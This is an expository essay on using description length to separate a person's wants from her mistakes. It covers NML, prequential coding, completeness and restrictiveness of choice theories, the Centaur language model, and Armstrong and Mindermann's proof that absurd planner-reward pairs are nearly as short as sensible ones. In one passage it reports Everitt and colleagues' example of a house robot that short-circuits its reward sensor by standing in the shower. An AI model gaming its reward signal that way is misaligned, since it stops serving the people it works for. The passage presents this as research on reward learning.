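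A model can be scored by using it to predict each of a person's choices from her earlier ones and adding up the bits needed to correct the predictions. Myung and colleagues explain in their 2006 tutorial that, for large samples, this total is roughly the fit plus the penalty for the number of parameters, so the model that compresses the data best has also predicted the successive choices best. But they add that Grünwald and de Rooij found quite different results when the model is wrong. A researcher who wants to know how well a model predicts human choice should therefore also test it on new choices.

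Bayesian methods often give scores similar to those from NML. If all probabilities of making a risky choice are treated as equally likely beforehand, a record of ten choices takes 8.95 bits to encode when eight are risky and 10.37 bits when seven are. These scores lead to the same conclusions as NML. In *Bayes Factors, Relations to Minimum Description Length, and Overlapping Model Classes*, Shiffrin, Chandramouli and Grünwald describe NML*, a variant that takes prior probabilities into account and brings the two approaches closer still.

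Later work with NML has often dealt with memory, where the data fall into a few categories and the sum is manageable. A University of Basel news page, *Archive for June, 2015* (2015), describes a paper by David Kellen that computes NML efficiently for such data and applies it to models of how people recognise things they have seen before. The flexibility of these models is known to matter a great deal when researchers compare their fits. Recognition is very different from spending, saving or exercising, so good results there do not establish that NML would pick the right model of those choices.

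### What is lost in leaving K behind

K takes every possible program into account, whereas NML compares only the models on the researcher's list. Suppose a person strictly alternates between the risky and the safe option. Over ten choices, a model in which she picks the risky option with some fixed probability needs 12.22 bits to encode her choices, so it appears to do worse than random guessing. If the list also includes a model in which she switches options with some fixed probability, that model needs only 3.16 bits. The researcher could not have learned from the first score that a better model existed.

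NML also doesn't count the length of the model itself. A model that predicts exactly the ten choices a person made has no parameters and fits perfectly, so its code length is zero bits. A two-part code would add ten bits for writing the model down. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the list of models before they see the data, or by adding the bits needed to name each model, but then they again have to choose a naming scheme.

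The score also depends on which data sets count as possible. Myung and colleagues give the example of seven heads in ten tosses. If the experimenter planned to stop after ten tosses, the complexity penalty is 2.22 bits. If she planned to continue until the seventh head, the experiment could have been any length, and the best-fit probabilities of ever longer experiments shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite. The same tosses then have no NML code unless she sets a maximum length or rules out very small chances of heads. Some statisticians hold that an experimenter's unfulfilled plans should not affect what the data show, and Wallace and Dowe criticised NML on this ground. Grünwald replies that stopping rules are not obviously irrelevant to a method about sending data over a channel.

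The most serious loss in using NML to separate wants from mistakes is that its score depends only on the probabilities a model gives to possible choices. Two models that allow the same range of predictions therefore get the same score, however long the descriptions of their planners and rewards are.

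## What large sets of human choices show about simplicity and prediction

Some datasets of human choices are now large enough to show how much of behaviour a short model can account for. The best come from choices between small gambles. Economists and psychologists have studied this task for decades and have theories of it that can be written in a line or two.

A theory's error rate is hard to interpret by itself because some behaviour is harder to predict. An analyst who correctly predicted the direction of a share price 55 per cent of the time would do very well, but an astronomer with the same success rate for planets would not. A useful score therefore has to compare a theory's accuracy with the best accuracy anyone could achieve.

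### How much of the predictable variation a theory captures

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, propose such a score. The *completeness* of a theory is the share of the predictable variation in the data that it captures,

κ = [e(base) − e(theory)] / [e(base) − e(best)],

where e is the expected prediction error. "Base" is a naive rule, "theory" is the theory with its best parameter values, and "best" is the best rule that uses the same information about each question. A theory that does no better than the naive rule scores 0, and one that leaves nothing to predict scores 1.

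If many people answer the same questions, a lookup table can stand in for the best rule. For each question, the table predicts other people's average answer.

The group's working paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), applies this to 50 lotteries with two possible outcomes each. For every lottery, 179 students in Zurich stated their certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment they would prefer to the lottery. The naive rule predicts that they will state the lottery's average payout. Under expected utility theory, a person values a sum z at z^α and weights each outcome by its true probability. *Cumulative prospect theory*, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, also lets people distort probabilities. One common version replaces a probability p with

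w(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ].

| Prediction rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory's error is still about two thirds of the naive rule's. But nearly all of that error comes from different students giving different answers to the same question, which no rule based only on the lottery can predict.

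The fitted α for gains is 1.02, so the value of money is almost proportional to the amount. The distortion of probabilities is large. With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.525, a 5 per cent chance is weighted as if it were 10 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance as if it were 61 per cent. If we count this distortion as part of the planner, the students have a reward with a very short description, roughly "more money is better", and a planner with a systematic bias. Expected utility theory, which uses a rational planner and can adjust only the reward, captures just 11 per cent of the predictable variation.

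The case for short rewards predicts this pattern. However, we can explain the data without putting w in the planner, since someone might overweight small chances because she enjoys long shots.

Short theories do less well on other tasks. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a one-parameter model of games in which two players choose at the same time. In the model, players differ in how many steps of reasoning they take about their opponent. It was 68 per cent complete on one set of games and 97 per cent on another, where one move was clearly the best reply to an opponent who plays at random. In a third task, people made up sequences of eight coin tosses, and the best theory for predicting the last toss from the first seven was only 24 per cent complete.

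Each task also had its own theory. Prospect theory, for example, does not predict how people imitate coin flips. The results therefore support short models of single tasks more strongly than one short planner for all of them.

### How much else the theory could have fitted

A theory can also be nearly complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost any answers. To test for this, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, fit theories to invented data. They define *restrictiveness* as

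r = E[d(theory, f)] / E[d(base, f)],

where f is a set of answers drawn at random from all those that meet some basic conditions. The distance d(theory, f) runs from f to the closest predictions the theory can make, and d(base, f) is the corresponding distance for the naive rule. A theory with r = 0 can fit any eligible answers, while a theory with r = 1 fits them no better than the naive rule does.

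An older measure, which Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991, is the fraction of possible data sets that a theory fits exactly. Suppose there are two questions with answers between 0 and 1. One theory requires the second answer to be higher than the first. Another divides the possible pairs of answers into a chessboard and allows only the black squares. Each theory allows half of all pairs, so they score the same on Selten's measure. But every pair of answers lies close to some black square, so the chessboard theory's restrictiveness is only about 0.02, compared with 0.30 for the other theory.

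For the lotteries, the invented answers had to lie between the two prizes, and a better lottery had to get a higher certainty equivalent. Across 1,000 invented data sets, prospect theory with three parameters had a restrictiveness of 0.28, meaning that it removed about 72 per cent of the naive rule's error, compared with 95 per cent on the real answers. A rival theory with two parameters, in which people especially dislike disappointing outcomes, was more restrictive at 0.47 but only 27 per cent complete. Much of prospect theory's success thus comes from its flexibility, though it still fits real answers clearly better than invented ones.

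An earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), shows what each parameter contributes. It uses a slightly different formula for restrictiveness, which gives 0.29 for the full theory.

| Adjustable parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value of money (α) | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Value of money and curvature of w (α, γ) | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Curvature and height of w (γ, δ) | 0.91 | 0.49 |
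| All three | 0.95 | 0.29 |

The two probability distortion parameters, δ and γ, score better on both completeness and restrictiveness than the pair that includes α, the parameter for the value of money. Adding α to δ and γ raises completeness by four points but lowers restrictiveness by twenty. The published version finds δ less useful because it adds a lot of flexibility for a small gain in fit, but both versions find the curvature parameter γ valuable.

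Completeness and restrictiveness do not combine into a single ranking, and *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) suggests an inherent trade-off between them. Description length offers a way to settle it. In *Theory as Data Compression*, Cueva (2026) replaces prediction error with code length and shows that the resulting counterpart of restrictiveness amounts to the flexibility penalty in normalised maximum likelihood. When he reanalysed the Zurich lottery data, simple models of distorted probabilities gave the shortest codes, ahead of the richer versions of prospect theory. His method is quite different from the one behind the table, so the agreement is some evidence that a short model is right for this task.

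Cueva finds something similar for impatience. Hyperbolic discounting can describe people who become less impatient about delays further in the future. A rival model with the same number of parameters can also describe people who become more impatient. In one experiment, people's choices showed decreasing impatience, but the usual criteria still selected the more flexible model because it fitted slightly better. The code-length criterion selected hyperbolic discounting.

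A theory can also score well for prediction without compressing the data. Cueva reanalysed an experiment on cooperation using theories that only list which choices they allow. The best of them did well on Selten's measure of success, which takes the share of observed choices a theory predicts correctly and subtracts the share of possible outcomes it allows. But encoding the choices with that theory took more bits than using no theory. Versions that assigned probabilities to the choices took fewer bits than using no theory.

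Fudenberg and colleagues would prefer the more restrictive of two equally accurate theories, partly because it may transfer better to new settings. They cite Andrews and colleagues (2022). *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* found that very flexible machine-learning models transferred less well than economic models in a similar lottery task. This matters for explaining behaviour across tasks, because a model can predict new choices very well in a familiar experiment and still fail in a different one.

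### Nearly ten thousand gambles

The Zurich students answered questions about only 50 lotteries. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports choices on 9,831 problems, more than thirty times as many as in the largest earlier data set. People chose between two gambles in each problem and were paid according to one of their choices.

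The researchers then trained neural networks, each with fewer constraints than the one before. The first could learn any function for the value of a payoff but had to multiply that value by the true probability, as expected utility theory does. The second could also learn how people distort probabilities, as in prospect theory. The third could combine the payoffs and probabilities of a gamble in any way but had to value each gamble separately. The last could use all the information about both gambles without constraint.

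The main measure was the squared error on about 1,000 problems not used to train the network. The error fell at every step. It fell more from the second network to the third than from the first to the second, and it fell most when the value of one gamble could depend on the other. Another measure was how often a network predicted which gamble most people would choose.

| Model | Majority choice predicted correctly |
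|---|---|
| Learned values, true probabilities | 81.41% |
| Learned values, learned distortion | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| No constraints | 84.81% |

The simple theories do well by this measure. Removing every constraint from expected utility theory corrected, on balance, fewer than one in five of its wrong predictions. However, the measure is coarse, because predicting that 51 per cent of people will choose a gamble counts the same as predicting that 90 per cent will.

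The *mixture of theories* is the researchers' attempt to get most of the network's accuracy from a more compact model. It has two functions for the value of money, one of which gives more weight to losses than to gains, and two for distorting probabilities. Small networks determine how to combine them for each problem. If one gamble is better than the other in every outcome, the model uses a fixed choice probability instead. It predicted choices in new problems about as well as the unconstrained network and needed less data. When the researchers adapted it to individual participants, its average squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard version of prospect theory.

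The ranking of the theories depended on the amount of data. With as little data as earlier studies had, theories devised by people tended to beat machine-learned ones, and cumulative prospect theory beat the older, non-cumulative version. Both rankings reversed with more data. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychological theories may have stayed simple because researchers had too little data to support complicated ones. If so, the success of short models reflects the size of past experiments as well as how people behave.

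### Predicting each choice from the earlier ones

Scoring a model by how well it predicts each choice from the earlier ones takes the amount of data into account. The method is called *prequential coding*, a name that the statistician Philip Dawid coined in 1984 from "predictive" and "sequential". The model updates its parameters after each choice, and the code length is

L = −Σ log₂ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

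Nobody has to transmit the parameters, because a receiver who has the same learning procedure can update them from the choices already decoded.

The person who makes eight risky choices out of ten might make the two safe ones last. A simple learning rule gives a risky choice a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r risky choices out of n. Under this rule, the first choice takes 1 bit to encode, the second takes 0.58, and all eight risky choices together take 3.17. The rule then gives a safe choice a probability of only one in ten, so the first safe choice takes 3.32 bits, and the second takes 2.46. The total is 8.95 bits, the same as the Bayesian score for this record. The order of the choices changes how many bits each one takes but not the total.

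When the method is applied to neural networks, slow learning adds to the total number of bits. For example, a simple theory might need 0.80 bits per choice from the start, while a network might need 1.10 bits for each of the first 5,000 choices and 0.74 bits for each one after that.

| Choices recorded | Simple theory | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 bits | 5,500 bits |
| 10,000 | 8,000 bits | 9,200 bits |
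| 30,000 | 24,000 bits | 24,000 bits |
| 100,000 | 80,000 bits | 75,800 bits |

After 10,000 choices, the network predicts the next choice better than the simple theory does, but the simple theory still gives the shorter description of the whole record. The network needs another 20,000 choices to make up for the extra bits its early mistakes added. An observer could avoid most of those extra bits by using the simple theory for the first 5,000 choices and the network after that. Describing 10,000 choices this way would take 7,700 bits, plus a few to state when to switch.

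In Peterson and colleagues' results, too, human theories predict better when data are scarce and networks predict better with more data. Their mixture of theories needed less data than the unconstrained network and ended up about as accurate. If this holds for probabilities as well as squared errors, the mixture would also give a shorter prequential code than the network.

### A language model trained on psychology experiments

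A network that starts from random weights has to learn everything from the choices. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the same name that starts with much more knowledge. The model is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights that Meta trained on a very large body of text. The researchers trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out in ordinary language, with more than ten million choices by more than 60,000 people.

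Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not seen in training better than existing cognitive models did. Because those people were doing experiments that Centaur had been trained on, the researchers also tested it on experiments with a new cover story, a changed structure, or a domain missing from the training data. They report that it generalised to all three. These tests matter more for whether one planner can handle many tasks, since a lookup table could also predict new participants in an old experiment.

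Critics soon questioned whether Centaur explained behaviour or only predicted it accurately. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) is one of several responses on the limits of prediction in cognitive science. Another objection is that Centaur can do things people cannot, such as repeating strings of digits far too long for human short-term memory.

The abstract of the published paper, which appears in NOMIS Foundation's *The Computer Science of Human Decisions*, addresses part of the criticism in advance by presenting such models as guides for developing theories. It also includes a case study of how to use one. On this view, Centaur would show researchers how much a shorter theory still misses across many tasks, as the unconstrained network did for gambles. That seems a reasonable use for it, but researchers would still have to find the shorter theory.

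The objection about digits concerns restrictiveness. A model that can reproduce behaviour no person shows may succeed partly because it is flexible. One could measure restrictiveness by training the same language model on invented choices and testing how well it predicts further choices from the same invented people. If it learned them almost as well as real choices, its accuracy on Psych-101 would be much weaker evidence that it had captured something specific to people.

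### Charging for the weights

The case for short models depends on whether Centaur's weights count towards its description length. Stored at 16 bits each, its 70 billion weights take up 1.12 trillion bits. A plain list of the ten million choices in Psych-101 would take only 50 million bits, even if each choice had 32 equally likely options.

The ranking can therefore depend entirely on how many bits the observer counts for the weights. Suppose a collection of classical models encodes ten million yes-or-no choices at 0.80 bits per choice, plus 300,000 bits for the models themselves. A fine-tuned language model encodes the same choices at 0.65 bits each. These rates are invented, but the language model is the same size as Centaur.

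| What the observer charges for | Language model | Classical models |
|---|---|---|
| Only the choices, given the final weights | 6.5 million bits | 8.3 million bits |
| The choices, with fine-tuning done prequentially | 6.8 million bits | 8.3 million bits |
| The choices and a list of the weights changed in fine-tuning | 1,127 million bits | 8.3 million bits |
| The choices and all the weights | 1,120,007 million bits | 8.3 million bits |

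The second row includes an assumed 0.3 million extra bits for learning from the choices one at a time. The third assumes that fine-tuning changes one weight in a thousand. A plain list of the choices would take 10 million bits, so in the last two rows the language model does far worse than no model. At a saving of 0.15 bits per choice, it would need about 7.5 trillion choices to offset the bits needed to describe all its weights.

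The prequential method avoids the added description length in the third row, because a receiver with the original language model can repeat the fine-tuning. It avoids the added length in the fourth row only if the receiver already has the original weights, or has the program and the enormous body of text needed to recreate them.

An observer could instead choose a description language with the language model built in. The invariance theorem allows this, but its additive constant could then be as large as a trillion bits, which is too large for the theorem to be useful for ten million choices.

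Whether to count the model's original weights as part of the description length depends on the question. If we want to know how briefly we can describe people's choices given what people have already written, we should leave the weights out. But that text may include reports of the experiments used in the test, in which case the model has been trained on some of the answers. If we want to know how simple human choice is in itself, we should count the weights. The total length is then only an upper bound on the complexity of human choice, and probably a very loose one, because the weights also store things like French grammar and chemistry that many of the experiments do not need.

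Classical models also draw on knowledge that their bit counts leave out. Tversky and Kahneman knew of many earlier choices between gambles when they wrote their formula, and the 0.3 million bits in the example do not include that knowledge. But anyone can use the formula without the experiments that inspired it, so its length is a fair measure of what the receiver needs. The formula is also tiny compared with any version of the language model.

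### Searching for short programs

A more direct way to look for short models is to search for programs. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro et al., 2025) does this with CogFunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites candidate programs and the search favours those that give the observed choices the highest probability. The researchers applied it to choices made by humans and two other species as they learned which options bring rewards, and report that the resulting programs outperformed the best existing cognitive models for each species.

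GeCCo, a related method, gives a language model a task description and has it write a cognitive model directly. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) extends the search for programs to reasoning.

The language model that wrote a program need not count towards the program's description length, because the receiver can run the program without it. This makes the program much easier to compare with a neural network. Suppose a program has 2,000 characters and takes at most 16,000 bits, while a small network with 5,000 weights takes 80,000. If the network saves 0.01 bits per choice, it gives a shorter total description only after 6.4 million choices, or after 640,000 if it saves 0.1 bits. Some researchers also train networks with very few units, which take fewer bits to describe. A network with 100 weights would take 1,600 bits, fewer than the program.

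But these searches do not yet minimise description length. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have judged the discovered models mainly by their fit and their agreement with existing theory. They have given less attention to whether a model's structure is plausible. A search that rewards only fit can keep adding clauses as long as each one makes the data slightly more probable. Counting the program's length as well would prevent this.

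Short programs are easier to read than networks, but their variable names can mislead. A program might contain one variable called "value" and another called "habit", and a reader would take "value" to represent what the person wants. Swapping the two names throughout would not change the program's predictions or its length.

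## Why the shortest decompositions include absurd ones

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that one can turn any planner and reward that together reproduce a person's behaviour into absurd pairs that make the same predictions. In these pairs, she wants nothing, wants whatever she happens to do, or wants the exact opposite of the original reward. Each change takes only a few extra bits, however complex the person is, so some absurd explanations of her behaviour are always almost as short as the shortest one.

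### Any reward fits any behaviour

Any reward can yield any policy, given the right planner. This is the first half of their Theorem 1, and the proof takes one line: let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. The second half is that if a planner can produce π at all, some reward makes it do so, which is true by definition.

A woman drinks tea at work and coffee at home, and never has any other drink to choose from. Her policy has two lines, π(work) = tea and π(home) = coffee. By Theorem 1, her policy fits a love of tea just as well as a hatred of tea.

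A cautious machine might still hope to serve her fairly well without knowing her reward. Let σ be the rule by which the machine chooses her drinks, V(σ, R) the total reward she can expect from that rule, and V*(R) the most that any rule could give her. The *regret* of σ is the shortfall,

Reg(σ, R) = V*(R) − V(σ, R).

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a limit on how small the machine can keep this shortfall. Whatever σ is,

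max Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(σ′, R),

where the maximum on the left is over all rewards R, and the one on the right is over all rewards and all rules σ′. For some reward, then, the machine does at least half as badly as it is possible to do.

Everitt and colleagues studied robots with faulty reward signals. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot does badly if it stays in the shower and the shower reading is false, or if it bakes cakes instead and the cake reading is false. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to people because an unknown planner distorts wants as they become behaviour, much as a broken sensor distorts a reward.

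The proof pairs each reward with its mirror image. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the mirror image of R is −R, and any rule that earns V under R earns −V under −R. The machine's regrets under R and −R therefore add up to

V*(R) + V*(−R),

which is the gap between the best and the worst that any rule could do under R. At least one of the two regrets must be half of this gap or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap gives the theorem.

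Suppose the machine brings the woman one drink a day, and she values either tea or coffee at 1 and the other at −1. If it always brings tea, its regret is 0 if she prefers tea and 2 if she prefers coffee. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 in either case. No rule has a worst-case regret below 1, which is half the maximum of 2. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with a related theorem, in which only one of two states carries a reward and nobody knows which. The best a machine can do is alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

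A reviewer of an earlier version of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought that this part added little to the theorem about faulty sensors, and advised them to emphasise simplicity more. That seems right. The bound describes the worst case for an observer who assumes nothing about planners, but it doesn't make that case likely. An observer who thinks simple explanations are more probable than complicated ones is already assuming something about planners.

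### Three absurd pairs

People usually avoid results like this one by preferring simpler hypotheses. Without any assumptions, a thousand sunrises are no reason to expect another. But "the sun rises every day" is shorter than "the sun rises every day until next Tuesday", which needs extra bits to specify the day. One might hope that absurd rewards need extra bits too.

To show that they may not, Armstrong and Mindermann build three pairs that they call *degenerate*. A degenerate decomposition puts all the information about behaviour into either the planner or the reward, so it cannot separate a person's mistakes from her successes. A *sensible* decomposition, by contrast, agrees with human judgements about what she wants and where she goes wrong. For the woman with the two drinks, a sensible decomposition might be that she prefers tea everywhere but reaches for coffee at home because the machine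 is on the counter.

The indifferent planner, written p_π, returns π for every reward. Armstrong and Mindermann combine it with a reward of zero for everything. Under this indifferent pair, the woman wants nothing, and she drinks tea at work and coffee at home because her planner returns that behaviour.

The greedy planner, p_g, picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward. It is paired with the reward R_π, which gives 1 to the action that π prescribes and 0 to every other action. At work, tea scores 1 and coffee 0, so the planner picks tea. At home, coffee scores 1 and tea 0, so it picks coffee.

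The anti-greedy pair combines the negative of the greedy planner with the reward −R_π. The negative of a planner treats every reward as its opposite, −p(R) = p(−R), so the negative of the greedy planner picks the action with the lowest reward. Under −R_π, tea at work scores −1 and coffee scores 0, so it picks tea. At home, coffee has the lower score, so it picks coffee.

| Pair | Score of the drink she takes | Score of the other drink | Regret per drink |
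|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the best available score is 0 and she gets −1, so her regret is 0 − (−1) = 1 each time. A footnote in the paper gives −1, which must be a slip, since regret cannot be negative under the paper's definition.

All three pairs reproduce her behaviour perfectly, but a machine built to help her would act differently depending on which one it used. With the indifferent pair, it could bring her anything. With the greedy pair, it would bring her exactly what she already takes, and it could never help her drink less coffee, even if coffee kept her awake. With the anti-greedy pair, it would bring her coffee at work and tea at home every day.

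Economists know a construction similar to the greedy pair. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey models in which people choose better options more often, but not always. In the simplest case, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. One can then always set each option's reward to the natural logarithm of how often the person chooses it. For the commuter who takes the tram nine days in ten, this gives −0.11 for the tram and −2.30 for the bus. Raising e to these powers returns 0.9 and 0.1, so the fit is perfect and her behaviour counts as optimal. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator and point out that it generally differs from the true reward.

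### What the absurd pairs cost

To compare the lengths of these pairs with those of other decompositions, Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations.

| Operation | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | a planner p | the pair (p, 0) |
| f₂ | a reward R | the pair (p_g, R) |
| f₃ | a pair (p, R) | the policy p(R) |
| f₄ | a pair (p, R) | the pair (−p, −R) |
| f₅ | a policy π | the indifferent planner p_π |
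| f₆ | a policy π | the reward R_π |

Each planner can be written as a short program. The greedy planner, for instance, needs a loop that goes through the available actions and stores the best one so far.

Composing the operations turns any compatible pair into a degenerate one. Applying f₃ to the pair gives the policy π. Applying f₅ to π gives the indifferent planner, and f₁ adds the zero reward. Alternatively, applying f₆ to π gives R_π, and f₂ adds the greedy planner. Applying f₄ to this greedy pair gives the anti-greedy one. The fourth conversion applies f₄ directly to the original pair.

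A programming language is *c-reasonable* if none of the four conversions ever lengthens the shortest description of a pair by more than c bits. In such a language, each of the three degenerate pairs is at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair (Proposition 7). This is because converting the shortest compatible pair produces a degenerate pair and adds at most c bits.

The proof uses no facts about the person, so it would apply equally to anything else that behaves, such as a thermostat. The absurd pairs need so few bits beyond those for the behaviour itself because they contain almost nothing else.

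The value of c seems tiny compared with the description of everything a person would do in every situation. In Python, once a program has defined the policy π, adding the indifferent planner and the zero reward takes another 27 characters, or 216 bits at eight bits per character. Adding the greedy planner and its reward instead takes 67 characters, or 536 bits. More compact languages should need fewer bits. These figures count only the code added to a program for π.

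The reviewer who wanted more emphasis on simplicity also worried that such a constant could be large, and asked for an upper bound. Armstrong and Mindermann don't give one in the published version. They call a language reasonable if its c feels "intuitively low enough", so readers will find the proposition only as convincing as the claim that some ordinary language has a small c.

They also admit that the result is false in some languages. For example, a language could use the single character "0" for the sensible pair and give every other pair an enormously long description. But even putting two minus signs in front of "0" would then have to take an enormous number of bits. A short name for the sensible pair is not enough to make the result false, because if the language can also apply a planner to a reward, a program can use that name to compute π, and the degenerate pairs become short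 too. To keep them long, the language's designer would have to make ordinary operations such as negation take many bits, and the only apparent reason to do that is to get the desired answer.

### A want and its opposite

The conversion f₄ turns the pair (p, R) into (−p, −R). If p(R) = π, then −p applied to −R also gives π, because the two minus signs cancel. According to Proposition 8, the lengths of the two pairs differ by at most c bits in a c-reasonable language. This is because f₄ adds at most c bits to the length of a pair and applying it twice restores the original, so neither pair can be more than c bits longer than the other.

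This applies to every pair, including the sensible one. Two readings of the woman who skips the gym predict the same visits. On the sensible reading, she wants to be fit, and her planner gives too much weight to immediate effort. On the mirrored reading, she wants to be unfit, and her planner works against that goal except when the effort is near. Joining the gym was then a mistake, and staying on the sofa was one of the few things she got right.

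A machine that acted on the mirrored reading would do more harm than one that chose at random, because it would try to maximise −R, which means minimising R. If the sensible reading is true, the machine's regret is the largest possible for any rule.

The mirrored pair is even harder to dismiss than the three degenerate ones, because its planner has a systematic bias and its reward is short and applies to many tasks. These are the features a good decomposition should have, according to the case for description length.

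Minus signs make the mirrored reading slightly longer than the sensible one, but the choice of language can reverse that difference. If the minus signs take three bits, and lengths translate into probabilities in the usual way, the sensible reading is eight times as probable, which would be enough for a machine to act on it. But suppose the language has a built-in command for finding the smallest value in a list and none for finding the largest. A planner that seeks the lowest reward is then slightly shorter than one that seeks the highest. A machine's conclusion about whether a woman wants to be healthy should not depend on which of two commands a programmer included.

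### Why more tasks do not help

Researchers usually respond to ambiguous rewards by collecting more data, which resolves some kinds of ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two kinds identified by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. The first arises because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, leaves the best policy unchanged. It is harmless because the person's order of preference stays the same. The second arises when different rewards lead to the same best policy in one environment but not in another, so more observation helps.

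Suppose a man walks past a bakery on his way to work every day. He may like the smell of bread, or the bakery may just be on the shortest route. If roadworks make another route shorter and he still walks past the bakery, we learn that he likes something about it. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that we can determine someone's rewards, up to a constant, by watching them in two environments that differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes.

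This inference assumes that we know how he turns wants into actions. If we don't, his detour may show that he loves bread, that he has failed to break a habit, or that he dislikes bread and reliably does what he dislikes. Observing him in more environments would not settle the matter, because his policy already specifies what he does with and without the roadworks, and the indifferent planner produces the same action in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore count this as a third kind of ambiguity.

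The ten-task example shows how few bits extra tasks add to the absurd pairs. The shortest description there was a biased planner with short rewards, at 1,100 bits including corrections. An observer can use that description to compute what the woman is expected to do on all ten tasks, then make the result the fixed output of an indifferent planner. All ten rewards are then zero, and the corrections are unchanged. At the Python rate, the total is about 1,316 bits, still well below the 1,600 bits of the rational planner with long rewards. If the conversion took only 20 bits, the total would be 1,120.

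The greedy pair does less well in that example because the score counts each reward's description separately. Each of the ten descriptions would have to include the whole 400-bit biased planner, for a total of at least 4,700 bits. If we instead described all ten rewards with a single program, it would include the biased planner only once, and the greedy pair would again be within a few hundred bits of the winner.

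An eleventh task might seem a better test if the observer has to fix the planner before seeing it and can then add only a reward. The indifferent planner fails because it ignores rewards and has no output stored for the new choices. The biased planner needs only another 17-bit reward and its usual corrections, so planners that use the reward have a real advantage here.

But the mirrored pair passes the same test. Its planner is −p, and on the eleventh task it needs the reward −R, which takes 17 bits and perhaps a few more for the minus sign. Many other pairs pass too. Let g be any reversible way of relabelling rewards, such as swapping the scores given to money and flattery. A planner that first undoes g and then applies p produces the same behaviour from g(R) as p does from R. If g has a short description, the new pair is nearly as short as the old one and carries over to new tasks just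 as well.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, likewise conclude that a preference for simplicity is in general not enough to recover what a person wants. They instead collect behaviour on tasks whose rewards are already known and train a model to predict rewards from behaviour. This works well on simulated robot tasks, even when the demonstrations are poor, provided that the relation between rewards and behaviour stays the same on new tasks.

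Knowing the reward on some tasks does break the symmetry. We could rule out the mirrored pair for the gym-goer if we knew that she wanted to win a game of chess and saw her play good moves. Rawat and Rust give a similar example from professional tennis, where Anderson and colleagues inferred what servers believe about the effect of serving in different directions. The inference relied partly on assuming that a server wants to win the game. That assumption is hardly controversial, but it does not come from the record of serves. A player who wanted to lose, and was wrong about which serves lose games, could have produced the same record.

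### Choosing a model and choosing a split

Description length can still be used to compare models that predict different choices, because with enough data the choice of language stops mattering. Suppose one model gives the commuter a 90 per cent chance of taking the tram and another gives her 80 per cent. If she really takes it nine days in ten, the second model needs about 0.053 more bits per day. If the language favoured the second model by 100 bits, that model would have the shorter total for about 1,900 days, but after that the first model would.

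Two pairs that yield the same policy show no such daily difference. If the sensible pair is 20 bits shorter than the indifferent one before the observer sees any behaviour, it is still 20 bits shorter after the observer has watched a lifetime of choices between tea and coffee. That advantage comes entirely from the language, so no observation can correct it if the language was a poor choice.

It is also far from clear that the sensible pair is shorter than the absurd ones. By Proposition 7, the absurd pairs are at most c bits longer than the shortest pair, whichever that is, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer.

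## Whether the sensible decomposition is longer than the absurd ones

Proposition 7 guarantees that the absurd pairs are almost as short as the shortest pair, but it does not establish which pair is the shortest. It could be the sensible one, in which case an observer who always chose the shortest pair would be right, even if the absurd pairs were only slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017), an early version of their paper, that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones. In the published version, this became the conjecture (Conjecture 9) that, for a human policy and a reasonable language, the sensible pair is not close to the shortest. Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 with the opposite possibility, the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, that the sensible pair happens to be the shortest way to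 generate the policy. He did not believe this, and suspected that simplicity would turn out to be insufficient for other reasons, but he thought the arguments for the conjecture were very weak evidence against the hypothesis.

### A record of mistakes

The main argument for the conjecture is that a sensible pair contains information that the absurd pairs lack. Suppose a woman will pay more for a chocolate if it tastes better, and also if her social security number ends in high digits. The two are alike as behaviour, since in each case the price she will pay changes with a circumstance. But most people would call the first a preference and the second a mistake, known as anchoring. Armstrong used much the same comparison in his answer to Kokotajlo.

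A sensible pair has to imply a verdict like this for almost every situation. The absurd pairs imply only very simple verdicts, either that she never makes a mistake or that she always does.

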